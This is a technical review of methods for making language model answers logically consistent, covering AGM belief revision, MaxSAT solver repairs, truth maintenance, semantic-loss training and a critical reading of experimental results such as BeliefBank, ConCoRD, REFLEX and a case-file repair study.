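Logicians studied how to give up beliefs long before language models existed. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, developed what became the dominant theory, known as AGM after their initials. It represents an agent's beliefs as a belief set, which contains all the logical consequences of its members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision*, which Hansson (2026) recently updated, describes three kinds of change:

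- Expansion adds a sentence and removes nothing.
- Contraction removes a sentence, along with whatever else must go so that it no longer follows.
- Revision adds a sentence and removes others where necessary to keep the set consistent.

Revising beliefs by a sentence means giving up its negation (contraction) and then adding the sentence (expansion). After the whale repair, the remaining answers imply "not fish", so deleting "fish" has the same effect as revising to "not fish". To be neutral, the system would also have to contract by "not fish", giving up enough that its answers no longer imply it. The philosopher Isaac Levi argued that people are committed to everything their beliefs imply, although they rarely work all of it out. By that standard, a system that keeps "mammal" is committed to "not fish" even if it replies "unknown".

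Belief sets can't represent the whale answers before the repair, though. A contradiction entails every sentence, so the belief set would contain every sentence, as it would for any other contradictory answers. Repair therefore needs a belief base, an alternative that Hansson did much to develop. It contains only the sentences someone put there, so the four answers stay separate and the system can withdraw one without losing the others.

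A MaxSAT repair revises the base of answers by the rules. In *A Consistency-Based Approach for Belief Change*, Delgrande and Schaub similarly revise a knowledge base by starting with the new sentence and including as much of the old base as is consistent. The repair automatically meets several AGM requirements. The result contains the rules, it is consistent as long as the rules are, and nothing changes if there was no conflict.

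However, the repaired list doesn't contain all its consequences, so "unknown" can appear beside answers that entail "no". The result also depends on how the model phrases its answers, whereas AGM treats logically equivalent sets of beliefs alike. Retracting the single answer "a whale is a mammal and a fish" removes both claims, but the system could keep "a whale is a mammal" if that were a separate answer. Asking whether a whale is a fish in two different wordings would also count the model's mistake twice.

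The most disputed AGM requirement is recovery, under which removing a belief and then adding it back should restore all the original beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recovery holds for AGM belief sets but not for belief bases. If the system deletes all four whale answers to become neutral and then learns that a whale is not a fish, its base contains nothing about lungs. Williams and Sims store "b or a" to prevent this loss. But recovery can restore too much. If an animal is not a fish because it is a reptile, the clause "fish or mammal" wrongly brings back "mammal" unless another rule prevents it.

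Logic alone doesn't determine which beliefs to give up, so the theory adds a ranking called epistemic entrenchment, and the least entrenched beliefs go first. Williams and Sims suggest ranking system laws and integrity constraints above contingent facts, much as a MaxSAT repair ranks hard rules above answers. One strategy in their program goes down the ranking level by level and deletes the beliefs at each level that conflict with each other or with higher ones. It deletes "fish" from the original whale answers, and all three height answers if they rank equally. A faster strategy keeps only the beliefs above the level where the first conflict appears, so it would also discard an unrelated answer with a confidence of 0.55, such as that whales live in the sea.

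Entrenchment only ranks beliefs, so no number of less entrenched beliefs can outweigh a more entrenched one. MaxSAT adds weights together, so two answers held with moderate confidence can outweigh one held with slightly more. Weights fit more naturally with the view of Doyle (1990), who considered the standards in existing theories too strict and, in *Rational Belief Revision*, proposed an economic one in which preferences select among the possible revisions.

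*Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision* (Dalal, 1988) compares assignments instead of sentences. Its method selects the assignments that satisfy the new information and differ from the old beliefs on the fewest atoms. The whale answers describe a single assignment, and the closest assignment that satisfies the rules differs from it only on "fish". If each answer concerns a different atom, Dalal's distance equals the number of retracted answers, so MaxSAT with equal weights minimizes the same quantity. When several assignments tie for closest, Dalal's method keeps them all, while a MaxSAT solver normally returns one. Weighting answers by their log-odds also departs from Dalal's method, since the solver can then retract two doubtful answers to keep a nearly certain one.

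### A repair loop that consults the model

Salla and colleagues cite belief revision as the inspiration for their repair loop, but they have the model propose the changes. When a new answer causes a conflict, the loop allows three actions:

- A "local flip" changes the new answer's label. Their example changes "entailed" to "unknown", which is a retraction in the terminology used here.
- A "local soften" keeps the label but weakens the recorded commitment. If the question was whether Ana has a key and the system also recorded that she works tonight, softening drops the second part.
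- A "selective retraction" withdraws or weakens earlier answers that appear in the core.

The system tries the first two before the third. After two failed attempts, it drops the new commitment and changes the label to "unknown". It also uses "unknown" if the solver exceeds its 30-second limit. If a repair would retract more than three earlier answers, the system abandons it and marks the whole set of answers "partial".

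The system chooses between proposals with the tie-breaking rules already described, which Salla and colleagues call a lexicographic objective. Applied to four typical repairs, with the most preferred first, it gives this order:

| Repair | Earlier answers retracted | Label changed | Literals recorded for the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soften the new answer | 0 | no | 1 |
| Change it to "unknown" | 0 | yes | 0 |
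| Flip it to its negation | 0 | yes | 1 |
| Retract one earlier answer | 1 | no | 1 |

Changing the new answer to "unknown" always restores consistency, so under a strict reading of the objective, the loop should never retract an earlier answer. It should also never flip the new one, since recording nothing is simpler. But letting the loop retract earlier answers slightly improved consistency in the experiments. This is probably because the system ranks only the repairs the model proposes, and the model doesn't always propose "unknown". For the same reason, the chosen repair may retract more than necessary, in which case the entailment proof doesn't apply to every retracted answer.

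The objective also protects earlier answers, unlike AGM revision, which always accepts the new sentence. This makes sense if the user has already acted on those answers, but a model's newest answer is not generally less reliable than its first.

The paper's own example conflicts with the objective. In it, a model answers that meeting A can overlap meeting B, and later that all overlaps respect the capacity of Room 1, which this overlap would exceed. The loop changes the earlier answer to "unknown", or to "contradicted" if that can be derived. By the argument above, the case file and the later answer together entail that the meetings can't overlap. But "contradicted" means that the case file alone refutes the statement. That label is correct if the file requires every overlap to respect the room's capacity. If the file gives only the sizes of the room and the meetings, the correct label is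 "unknown".

### Answers that rested on the retracted one

A repair can keep an answer after retracting its only justification. Suppose a model outputs that a whale is a mammal (confidence 0.9), is a fish (0.6), lays eggs (0.7) and gives birth to live young (0.6), with the explanation that whales lay eggs because fish do. The hard rules are that nothing is both a mammal and a fish, and that no animal both lays eggs and gives birth to live young. The repair that gives up the least total confidence retracts "fish" and "live young" but keeps "lays eggs", even though the explanation for it depended on "fish". If "lays eggs" is retracted along with "fish", "live young" can be restored, and the remaining answers, "mammal" and "live young", are both true.

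Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, handle such cases by recording the reasons for each belief. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026; a different group wrote QXR) applies the idea to conversations with language models. A language model classifies each utterance as one or more of eight operations, such as observing, hypothesizing, supporting or revising. A program then updates its records, which show what other claims each claim rests on and whether it is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

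To find what a retraction affects, the program looks up the claims that list the retracted one as support, then the claims that list those, and so on until it finds no more. When "fish" is retracted, the first step finds "lays eggs". If the model had inferred from egg-laying that whales don't suckle their young, the second step would find that claim too. The program reports these claims but doesn't change their standing, so the system still has to handle them.

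He, Hu and colleagues tested this on 64 scenarios with known dependencies. A single step found exactly the right claims in 13 scenarios, and the full search did so in all 64. The program received correct records, so the test confirms only that the search works. Without the program, GPT-4o was exactly right in 61 scenarios when given a text of 51,000 tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and in all 64 when given only the relevant part. The main advantage of the search is therefore that it needs no call to a language model and takes less than a microsecond after 2,000 turns.

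Creating accurate records is harder. In a scripted 13-turn conversation between engineers, the models' F1 scores for classifying the operations ranged from 0.59 to 0.91, even with the most informative prompt. GPT-4o did much better on a benchmark with explicit edits, recording the removal of a premise in 4,355 of 4,361 cases. Both tests cover only what speakers said, but the reason a model gives for an answer may not be what produced it.

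The definition of support is also too strict for claims with several independent reasons. He, Hu and colleagues call a claim grounded only if everything it rests on is still accepted. Suppose "lungs" rests both on "mammal" and on the observation that whales surface to breathe. If someone withdraws the observation, the claim is no longer grounded, even though "mammal" alone is enough to support it. Adding evidence can therefore make a claim more likely to lose its grounded status. A truth maintenance system avoids this by dropping a derived belief only when no justification for it remains.

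A MaxSAT system can handle simple dependencies without separate records by storing the inference instead of its conclusion. It would replace the soft commitment "lays eggs" in the egg example with the soft clause "not fish or lays eggs", also with weight 0.7. Once "fish" is false, that clause is satisfied whether or not whales lay eggs, so the repair that violates the least total weight retracts only "fish" and keeps "live young".

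### The model may repeat the old answer

None of these repairs changes the model, so the model may output again that a whale is a fish. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025) point out in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration* that a solver can make answers consistent within one call, but this doesn't carry over to other calls. The system therefore has to store the repaired answers. It can return a stored answer when the same question comes up again, but for related questions it has to use the stored answers to influence the model.

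One way to handle a retracted answer is to include the repaired answer in later prompts, as BeliefBank does. The program in *Grounded Continuation* similarly adds a summary of what has changed to the model's context. If the model had answered that a whale is a fish, the prompt should include "a whale is not a fish", because the model might repeat its old answer if the prompt only left it out. However, including repaired answers can spread a mistake. If an answer was wrongly changed to "a lungfish has no lungs", the model might then answer that a lungfish doesn't breathe air.

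The system should also mark a flipped answer as derived. If it stored "not fish" as an independent commitment with its own weight, a later correction that rejected "mammal" would have to outweigh both "mammal" and "not fish", even if "not fish" had no support except "mammal".

The other way is to train the model to be consistent. Calanzone and colleagues use a semantic loss, a penalty that is small when the model gives most of its probability to combinations of answers that satisfy a rule:

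loss = −ln(total probability of the combinations that satisfy the rule)

Suppose a model gives "mammal" a probability of 0.9 and "fish" 0.6. If we treat these as independent, the probability that both are true is 0.54, so the rule against being both holds with probability 0.46 and the loss is 0.78. Training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the loss. Lowering "fish" to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.09, but lowering "mammal" to 0.1 would reduce it to 0.06. Training on the rule alone therefore doesn't identify which answer is wrong. Calanzone and colleagues address this by including known facts in training, so that the "if" part of a rule has its correct truth value.

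They first used the semantic loss to train Macaw-Large, a question-answering model with 770 million parameters, on BeliefBank facts about seven animals and plants, and tested it on 85. Its F1 score for factual accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.96, and its consistency with the "if A then B" rules rose from 0.83 to 0.99. ConCoRD, which uses a MaxSAT solver, scored 0.91 on both. Ordinary training on the same facts gave an F1 score of 0.03, because about 90% of the facts were false and the model learned to call almost everything false. With 75% of the available training facts, ordinary training did about as well as the semantic loss.

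The comparison with ConCoRD favours training. The trained model learned from BeliefBank's own rules, which also determined many of the test labels, while ConCoRD had to estimate the relations. The result shows that a model can learn a known set of rules well, but it is weaker evidence that training beats a solver given the same rules.

The researchers then trained Meta's Llama-2-7B with different kinds of rules. In the table, implication consistency is how often the model accepts B when it accepts A, given a rule "if A then B". Negation consistency is how often it gives opposite verdicts on a statement and its negation.

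| Model | Factual F1 | Implication consistency | Negation consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, untrained | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Trained on negation | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Trained on implications | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Trained on both | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Llama-2-70B, untrained | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.13 |

The model trained only on implications followed them almost perfectly but gave the same verdict on a statement and its negation 99% of the time. Training on both kinds of rule gave a much better balance, and the smaller model then did better than an untrained model ten times its size. Calanzone and colleagues conclude that training did not harm fluency, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 52.3 to 62.2.

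Training also requires access to the model's parameters and rules that are known in advance, and a wrong rule is harder to remove from a trained model than from a list. Training also doesn't enforce the rules when the model answers. Even the Llama model trained on both kinds of rule broke about a quarter of the implications that applied to its answers. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) also distinguishes between training on rules and enforcing them, for other neural networks. It found that the semantic loss hardly changed average performance when the formulas were correct, though it helped on heavily constrained tasks such as sudoku. Calanzone and colleagues suggest combining their method with a solver, which would then have fewer conflicts to repair.

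## What repair has cost and gained in experiments

A solver can make any set of answers consistent with satisfiable rules, if necessary by withdrawing every answer. High consistency after a repair therefore doesn't show that the answers improved, so experiments also have to measure the change in accuracy. That change depends partly on how the experimenters score withdrawn answers.

### How to score a retraction

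Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 of them right. A system then retracts 12 answers, 9 wrong and 3 right, which leaves 77 right answers out of 88. The experimenters could report any of the last three rows as the accuracy after repair:

| Treatment of the 12 answers | Right answers | Out of | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 80 | 100 | 80% |
| Retract them and leave them out of the score | 77 | 88 | 87.5% |
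| Flip them | 86 | 100 | 86% |
| Retract them and count them as failures | 77 | 100 | 77% |

Accuracy on the remaining answers is easy to improve, because it rises whenever the retracted answers are wrong more often than the answers as a whole, which here means more than 20% of the time. If only 4 of the 12 retracted answers had been wrong, the system would have discarded 8 right answers, but accuracy on the remaining 88 would still have risen from 80% to 81.8%. Flipping raises accuracy only if more than half of the flipped answers were wrong, so flipping the same 12 answers would have lowered accuracy on all 100 to 76%.

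If every retraction counts as a failure, accuracy can't rise. This scoring is too harsh when a missing answer does less harm than a false one, and when "unknown" is sometimes correct.

### Measuring consistency

Salla and colleagues mainly measure the satisfiable-set rate, the share of question sets in which the final commitments and the rules can all be true at once. A single conflict makes a set fail, so longer sets fail more often even if each answer is equally reliable.

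Revision cost is the smallest number of commitments that must change to make a set satisfiable, averaged over sets. It is 1 for the original whale answers, because changing "fish" is enough.

Conditional constraint violation is the share of applicable rules that the answers break. The consistency score in BeliefBank and its successors is 1 minus this share, so the original whale answers, with a consistency of 0.4, have a violation of 0.6. Flipping the "fish" answer reduces the violation to 0, partly because the rules about fish no longer apply.

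Scores on these measures are not comparable with each other. A model could satisfy 90% of the applicable rules and still have a satisfiable-set rate of 0 if every set contained one broken rule.

### Repairing answers about case files

The case-file study is the most detailed test of a repair loop so far. It uses 390 files: 120 relational puzzles, 100 schedules, 80 sets of policies and 90 files with missing information. The files come with 2,450 sets of about five questions each. Salla and colleagues set aside a tenth of the files for testing, so the results presumably come from 39 files and about 245 sets.

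They ran the main methods on five open models. In the direct method, the model gives a label without written reasoning. "Check" means that the solver tests each new answer and the system changes it to "unknown" if it causes a conflict. "Check and repair" first gives the model a chance to propose a better revision. DeepSeek-R1, the most accurate of the five, had these results:

| Method | Accuracy | F1 for "unknown" | Satisfiable-set rate | Revision cost | Running time |
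|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 1.9 | 1.00 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 1.7 | 1.16 |
| Majority of 20 samples | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 1.6 | 2.75 |
| Check | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.30 |
| Check and repair | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.3 | 1.55 |

Majority voting gave the most accurate answers, but more than a third of its sets of answers were still contradictory, because it decides each question separately. It also took longer than repair. Its twenty samples need roughly twenty times the computation of one and presumably ran in parallel, so the difference in computation is probably larger than the difference in running time.

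The other models followed the same pattern:

| Model | Accuracy: direct | Accuracy: step by step | Accuracy: repair | Accuracy: voting | Satisfiable: direct | Satisfiable: voting | Satisfiable: repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.94 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
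| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.88 |

Repair raised accuracy by 4 or 5 points over the direct method, but the solver may account for little of that gain. The prompt that extracts commitments includes the model's written reasoning, so the repair loop apparently starts from step-by-step answers. Compared with step-by-step answers, repair raised accuracy by one point, and the check alone lowered it by two. The drop is unsurprising, because a retraction counts as a failure here unless the case file leaves the question open. Some retractions were on such questions, since DeepSeek-R1's F1 for "unknown" is higher with the check than with any other method.

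Solver-guided repair of translated puzzles wasn't more accurate than step-by-step reasoning either. Sarkar values it because it certifies the answers it returns and never makes up a solution.

Salla and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. These are averages over the five models:

| Version | Accuracy | Satisfiable-set rate | Revision cost | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
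| No solver | 0.77 | 0.52 | 2.2 | 1.00 |
| Check only | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.8 | 1.29 |
| Repair without the core | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.6 | 1.42 |
| Repair with the core | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.4 | 1.51 |
| Same, but revising only the newest answer | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 1.48 |
| Same, but with one attempt instead of two | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.5 | 1.43 |

The satisfiable-set rate rose by 39 points, and the check accounts for 32 of them. Supplying the core added only 3 points, or about seven of the 245 sets, and the differences in the last two rows amount to about five sets. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the smaller effects could be due to chance.

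After repair, the rate was highest for schedules (0.93) and lowest for files with missing information (0.88). Salla and colleagues say that schedules and similar problems gained the most, but they report no results by subject before repair, so readers can't verify this.

The paper describes a method that shows the model its earlier answers, as an ordinary chatbot does, but gives no results for it, so we can't compare it with the solver. If that method already prevented most contradictions, the solver would help much less.

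### Figures that do not fit together

The case-file study reports conflicting accuracies in its main results and in a lighter test of eight models. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.85 after repair in the main results, but from 0.68 to 0.71 in the lighter test. Qwen2.5-72B's direct accuracy is 0.79 in the main results and 0.65 in the lighter test. The lighter test may have used other questions or settings, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. Answers in the lighter test were more often consistent, even though they were less accurate. DeepSeek-R1's satisfiable-set rate in that test was 0.62 before repair and 0.97 after it.

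The check-only version changes every conflicting answer to "unknown", yet 16% of its sets remained unsatisfiable. One possible reason is that the scoring extracts the commitments again from the final answers and sometimes gets different ones. Time-outs and unreadable commitments can't explain these failures, because they also lead to "unknown".

Salla and colleagues argue that the gains don't come from answering "unknown" more often, because the share of such answers hardly changed. But in the version that only checks, changing an answer to "unknown" is the only way to resolve a conflict. In the lighter test, the check raised DeepSeek-R1's satisfiable-set rate by 30 points. With about five answers per set, changing at least one answer in 30% of the sets should raise the share of "unknown" answers by about 6 points, but the reported rise is 1 point.

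The reported revision cost of 1.9 is also higher than the other figures seem to allow. A minimal repair never has to change more answers than are wrong, because the right answers are consistent with each other and with the case file. At an accuracy of 0.80, a set of 5.1 answers contains about 1.0 wrong answer on average, and allowing for extraction errors at the reported rate of about 7% raises the limit to about 1.4. Averaging over only the unsatisfiable sets could explain a higher cost, but each of those sets needs at least one change, which doesn't fit the reported cost of 0.3 after repair. Perhaps the study counts several commitments for a single answer.

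The gains also vary less across models than one would expect with about 245 sets. In all five models, accuracy rises by exactly one point from step-by-step reasoning to repair, and by exactly one more from repair to voting. Step-by-step reasoning raises the satisfiable-set rate by exactly four points in each model.

It is still credible that repair makes more sets satisfiable, because any working check will do that. The one-point gain in accuracy is much less certain. Salla and colleagues say they have released the benchmark and evaluation scripts, so another group could repeat the measurements.

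### Facts about animals and plants

The earlier systems had no "unknown" label and flipped answers instead. In 2021, Kassner and colleagues tested BeliefBank on 12,525 statements about 85 animals and plants. They asked the questions in ten batches and ran the solver over all the answers so far after each batch. Most of the statements are false, so a system could score well on plain accuracy by rejecting everything. They therefore used the F1 score for true statements:

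F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of accepted statements that are true, and recall is the share of true statements that the system accepts. After the last batch, the scores in percent were as follows:

| Method | F1 | Consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 69.3 | 72.5 |
| Random earlier answers about the same animal or plant in the prompt | 77.8 | 72.3 |
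| Most relevant earlier answers in the prompt | 79.5 | 81.0 |
| Solver | 85.8 | 96.0 |
| Solver and relevant answers in the prompt | 86.6 | 97.0 |

The solver raised F1 by 16.5 points. F1 with the solver was only 72.3 after the first batch but rose with every later one, because each new answer added evidence about the others. Including earlier answers in the prompt helped most while that evidence was scarce, adding 3.5 points to the solver's F1 after five batches but only 0.8 at the end.

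Accuracy and consistency can change independently. In the second row, adding random earlier answers about the same animal or plant made the model's answers considerably more accurate but no more consistent.

The quality of the earlier answers mattered too. Kassner and colleagues also tried collecting all the model's original answers first, then repeating every question with the most relevant ones in the prompt. This gave an F1 of only 74.5, even though every question could draw on answers to all the others. In another small test, a person corrected the wrong answers, an average of six, after the first batch. Final F1 and consistency each rose by 2 points more than the corrections alone accounted for.

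A year later, Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on nearly the same statements. They compared relations estimated by an entailment model with BeliefBank's collected rules, using two sizes of the question-answering model Macaw:

| Measure | Model | No repair | Estimated relations | Collected rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | Macaw-Large | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.862 |
| F1 | Macaw-3B | 0.855 | 0.931 | 0.905 |
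| Consistency | Macaw-Large | 0.835 | 0.920 | 0.934 |
| Consistency | Macaw-3B | 0.871 | 0.947 | 0.936 |

ConCoRD and BeliefBank both use Macaw-Large, but its F1 without repair is 0.831 in ConCoRD and 0.693 in BeliefBank. ConCoRD doesn't explain the gap, and different wording of the questions is a likely cause. Because the starting scores differ, the repaired scores of 0.914 for ConCoRD and 0.858 for BeliefBank don't show that ConCoRD is the better system. It is more useful to compare the gains from BeliefBank's rules, which added 16.5 points to the weaker set of answers but only 3.1 to the stronger one, though the two systems also weighted the rules differently.

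Mitchell and colleagues found that the solver corrected 723 of Macaw-3B's answers and made 277 right answers wrong. About 72% of its changes were therefore right, close to the 75% in the 100-answer example. The net gain of 446 right answers is only 3.5% of the 12,636 statements, but F1 rose by 7.6 points. F1 rose more because it doesn't count the many false statements that the model had already rejected.

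Part of the gain depended on an adjustment to how entailments are scored. If a true statement has many consequences and the model wrongly rejects a few of them, the solver may reject the true statement to avoid breaking the entailment rules. ConCoRD counteracts this by raising the score when a statement and its consequence are both accepted. The adjustment raised Macaw-3B's F1 after repair from 0.886 to 0.931 but made almost no difference for Macaw-Large.

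ConCoRD also improved answers to questions about pictures. With the model LXMERT, it chose between the two most likely answers to each of 6,751 questions and raised accuracy from 65.6% to 70.6%. Choosing the right answer whenever it was one of the two would have given 82.4%. The solver took little time, averaging less than 4 milliseconds per question on the statements about animals and plants, but Mitchell and colleagues had to set a time limit because one batch was too hard to solve quickly.

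### More consistency, hardly more accuracy

REFLEX produced a very different result in 2023. Kassner and colleagues tested it on three collections of multiple-choice science questions that require some reasoning, using a model with 11 billion parameters. The scores are percentages:

| Collection | Questions | Consistency before | Consistency after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
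| EntailmentBank | 339 | 87.0 | 96.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 |
| OBQA | 500 | 88.2 | 95.9 | 74.0 | 75.0 |
| QuaRTz | 784 | 85.7 | 96.6 | 80.2 | 80.0 |

Consistency rose by 8 to 11 points. The changes in accuracy amount to about two more right answers on EntailmentBank, five more on OBQA and two fewer on QuaRTz, so they could easily be due to chance.

The scoring was fairly lenient towards missing answers. If the system chose none of k options, it received 1/k of a point, which is what random guessing would earn on average. Under this rule, the 12 retractions among the 100 yes-or-no answers would earn 6 points, and accuracy would be 83%.

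Kassner and colleagues also measured which rules produced the gain in consistency, using a separate part of EntailmentBank. Consistency was 96.1% with all the rules, 90.4% without the rules linking each statement to its negation, 93.8% without the rules linking premises to conclusions, and 95.8% without the rule about choosing one option. Much of the repair therefore consisted of correcting cases where the system had accepted or rejected both a statement and its negation.

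### Why the gains in accuracy differ

BeliefBank's model had a recall of about 98% and a precision of about 54%, so for every 100 true statements, it accepted 98 along with about 83 false ones. Almost all its mistakes were therefore false statements that it accepted, which BeliefBank's rules were well suited to catch. To reach an F1 of 85.8 at the same recall, the solver had to cut the false ones from about 83 to about 30.

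Exclusion rules are good at finding such errors. If a model classifies a pine as both a plant and a vertebrate, at least one of those answers must be false, because the rule is that nothing can be both. The model's other answers help identify which one, since it also classifies a pine as a tree, and trees are plants. A model that wrongly rejected true statements would violate these rules much less often.

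The rules also contained information that the model's answers did not. Many of the correct labels followed from the rules, so the solver was enforcing part of the answer key. This makes BeliefBank a favourable test of repair.

REFLEX had no such outside source, because the same model supplied the answers and the rules. A model may well generate premises that support its own false beliefs. Kassner and colleagues attributed about 30% of the errors they examined to false beliefs that the solver failed to correct, because the model was very confident in them or the evidence against them was weak or missing. In one case, the model had high confidence that river deltas are water reservoirs and that a reservoir could always provide fresh water. The solver combined these into the false answer that river deltas could always provide fresh water, which the model had originally rejected.

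The tests also differed in that BeliefBank's score counted every statement, while accuracy in REFLEX depended only on the chosen option and not on the many other statements in the belief graph. Even without the solver, the model chose the option with the highest confidence, so it never submitted two incompatible options, even when it accepted both. Repairing the supporting statements could therefore make the explanation more consistent without changing the choice.

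Finally, F1 makes BeliefBank's gain look larger than plain accuracy would. If about 10% of the statements are true, the numbers above imply 85 errors per 1,000 statements before repair and 32 after it, so plain accuracy would have risen from about 91.5% to 96.8%. That gain of about 5 points is much smaller than the 16.5-point gain in F1, but still much larger than the gain in REFLEX.

### Tests on recent models

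No published experiment seems to have used a solver to repair a recent frontier model's own answers. The eight models in the case-file study are all open models from 2025 or earlier, and the other systems used much older ones. Kassner and colleagues expected REFLEX to work with newer and larger models but noted that nobody had tested this.

The closest test with newer models is QXR, in which He and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. However, QXR used a language model instead of a solver to judge consistency, and its claims came from datasets.

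Recent models still contradict themselves. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on 350 families of logically related questions. The model answered 98.9% of the basic questions correctly, but it was consistent across the whole family in only 86.6% of cases. *ChaosBench-Logic* (2026), a benchmark about chaotic physical systems, likewise reports more than 90% accuracy on single questions and much weaker coherence over several turns. It suggests having a symbolic program check a model's answers against rules such as "chaotic implies deterministic".

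It is less clear how much a solver could add. Flipping answers can't raise accuracy by more than the share of answers that are wrong, so GPT-5.4 could gain at most 1.1 points on the basic questions. It could gain more on the reworded questions, where a solver could use the rule that equivalent questions have the same answer.

Extended reasoning may remove some of these contradictions before the solver runs. It raised the consistency of the smaller GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%. GPT-5.4's overall consistency stayed at 86.6%, and its accuracy on the basic questions fell to 92.9%, because reasoning introduced new errors on questions about quantifiers such as "all" and "some". On the other questions, its consistency rose from 85.7% to 97.7%.

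Repair seems unlikely to improve a current model's answers on simple facts as much as it did in BeliefBank, since few current models would classify a poodle as a bathroom. Longer case files with reliable rules would be a better test. The test should compare repair against the same model using extended reasoning with its earlier answers in the prompt, and report how many correct answers the solver withdrew.

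## When a consistent set of answers is less accurate

If the rules are true, removing every wrong answer leaves only true ones, which are consistent with each other and with the rules. The wrong answers therefore form a correction set, so there are at least as many errors as there are answers in the smallest possible repair. For example, if the smallest repair retracts three answers, at least three are wrong.

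One can derive a similar bound by hand from unsatisfiable cores. When two cores have no answer in common, each must contain a separate error, so at least two answers are wrong. Extraction mistakes also count as errors, because the solver receives only the recorded literals.

The bound can be far too low. If a model answers every question as though a whale were a fish, it gives four wrong answers that don't conflict, so the bound is zero. The smallest repair also doesn't identify the errors. When the model answers that a whale is a mammal, is a fish and has gills, retracting "mammal" is enough to remove the conflict, but "mammal" is the only correct answer. If the system then flips "mammal", the three answers are consistent but all wrong.

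### Errors with a common cause

Log-odds weights often prevent this mistake, but they assume that errors are independent. If the model's confidence is 0.99 for "mammal" and 0.95 each for "fish" and "gills", the weights are 4.60, 2.94 and 2.94. Retracting "mammal" removes a weight of 4.60, while retracting the other two removes 5.89, so the solver retracts "mammal", the only true answer.

But the model may answer "gills" only because it classifies whales as fish. If the two errors always occur together, the probability that both answers are wrong is 0.05, not 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. The pair should then count once, with a weight of 2.94, and retracting "fish" and "gills" is the better repair.

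The errors don't have to coincide every time for the repair to reverse. Let c be the probability that both answers are wrong, which makes the probability that both are right 0.9 + c. If errors about "mammal" are independent of the other two, keeping "mammal" is the more probable repair when

0.99c > 0.01(0.9 + c)

This holds when c is above about 0.0092, which means that "gills" is wrong in more than about 18% of the cases where "fish" is wrong. If the errors were independent, "gills" would be wrong in 5% of those cases.

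When two answers are known to have a common cause, a system can give the solver a single soft clause for the pair. The soft clause is a new atom g with weight 2.94, and the hard clauses "not g or fish" and "not g or gills" make g false if either answer is rejected. Rejecting one or both answers therefore adds the 2.94 penalty only once. It is hard to know which answers to group this way. Answers that the rules connect are plausible candidates, since a model that has learned that fish have gills is likely to get both wrong at once.

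Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether one model's errors on different questions occur together. Small models answered the same questions 30 to 100 times, and Ali looked for groups of questions that a model got right or wrong on the same passes. With a separate random seed for every answer, none of the 12 runs contained a detectable group. Groups appeared when all the questions in a pass shared a seed or the same worked examples in the prompt.

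The test covers only random variation around what a model has learned, so its result is less reassuring than it sounds. A model that always classifies whales as fish gets both questions wrong on every pass, and Ali excluded questions with such stable results. The test is also weak for small groups of questions. In simulations, it detected a factor shared by nine questions at most a quarter of the time, so it would probably miss one shared by three or four answers about a whale. The test does give a practical reason to use a separate seed for each answer when estimating confidence by repeated sampling, because a shared seed adds a common cause unrelated to the subject.

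Other models' answers aren't necessarily independent evidence either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that different models make correlated errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A system that added all 15 answers as separate soft clauses would count a shared misconception up to 15 times.

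### What one wrong answer costs

Gui and Shen (2026), in *How Much Does One Wrong Answer Cost?*, calculate how far an error spreads when a system settles a list of yes-or-no questions in sequence. If the rules and the accepted answers imply an answer to the next question, the system uses that answer without asking the model. Otherwise it asks the model and keeps the reply permanently. They prove that the final result is the same as when the system asks the model every question, accepts each answer that is consistent with the earlier ones, and flips the rest.

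Suppose the rules are true and exactly one of the model's answers would be wrong. Let k be the number of facts that this answer would change if the system accepted it, including the fact it is about. If the system settles any of the other k − 1 facts first, the correct answer there rules out the wrong one. The system therefore accepts the error only if its question comes first among the k. In a random order, the probability of this is 1/k, and the error then makes k facts wrong. The average cost is

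(1/k) × k = 1 fact

This holds whenever every rule has at most two literals, except that an error about a fact the rules alone determine leaves no facts wrong after the repair. Without repair, each wrong answer also leaves one fact wrong. So when errors are rare, accepting answers one at a time in random order makes them consistent but no more accurate on average.

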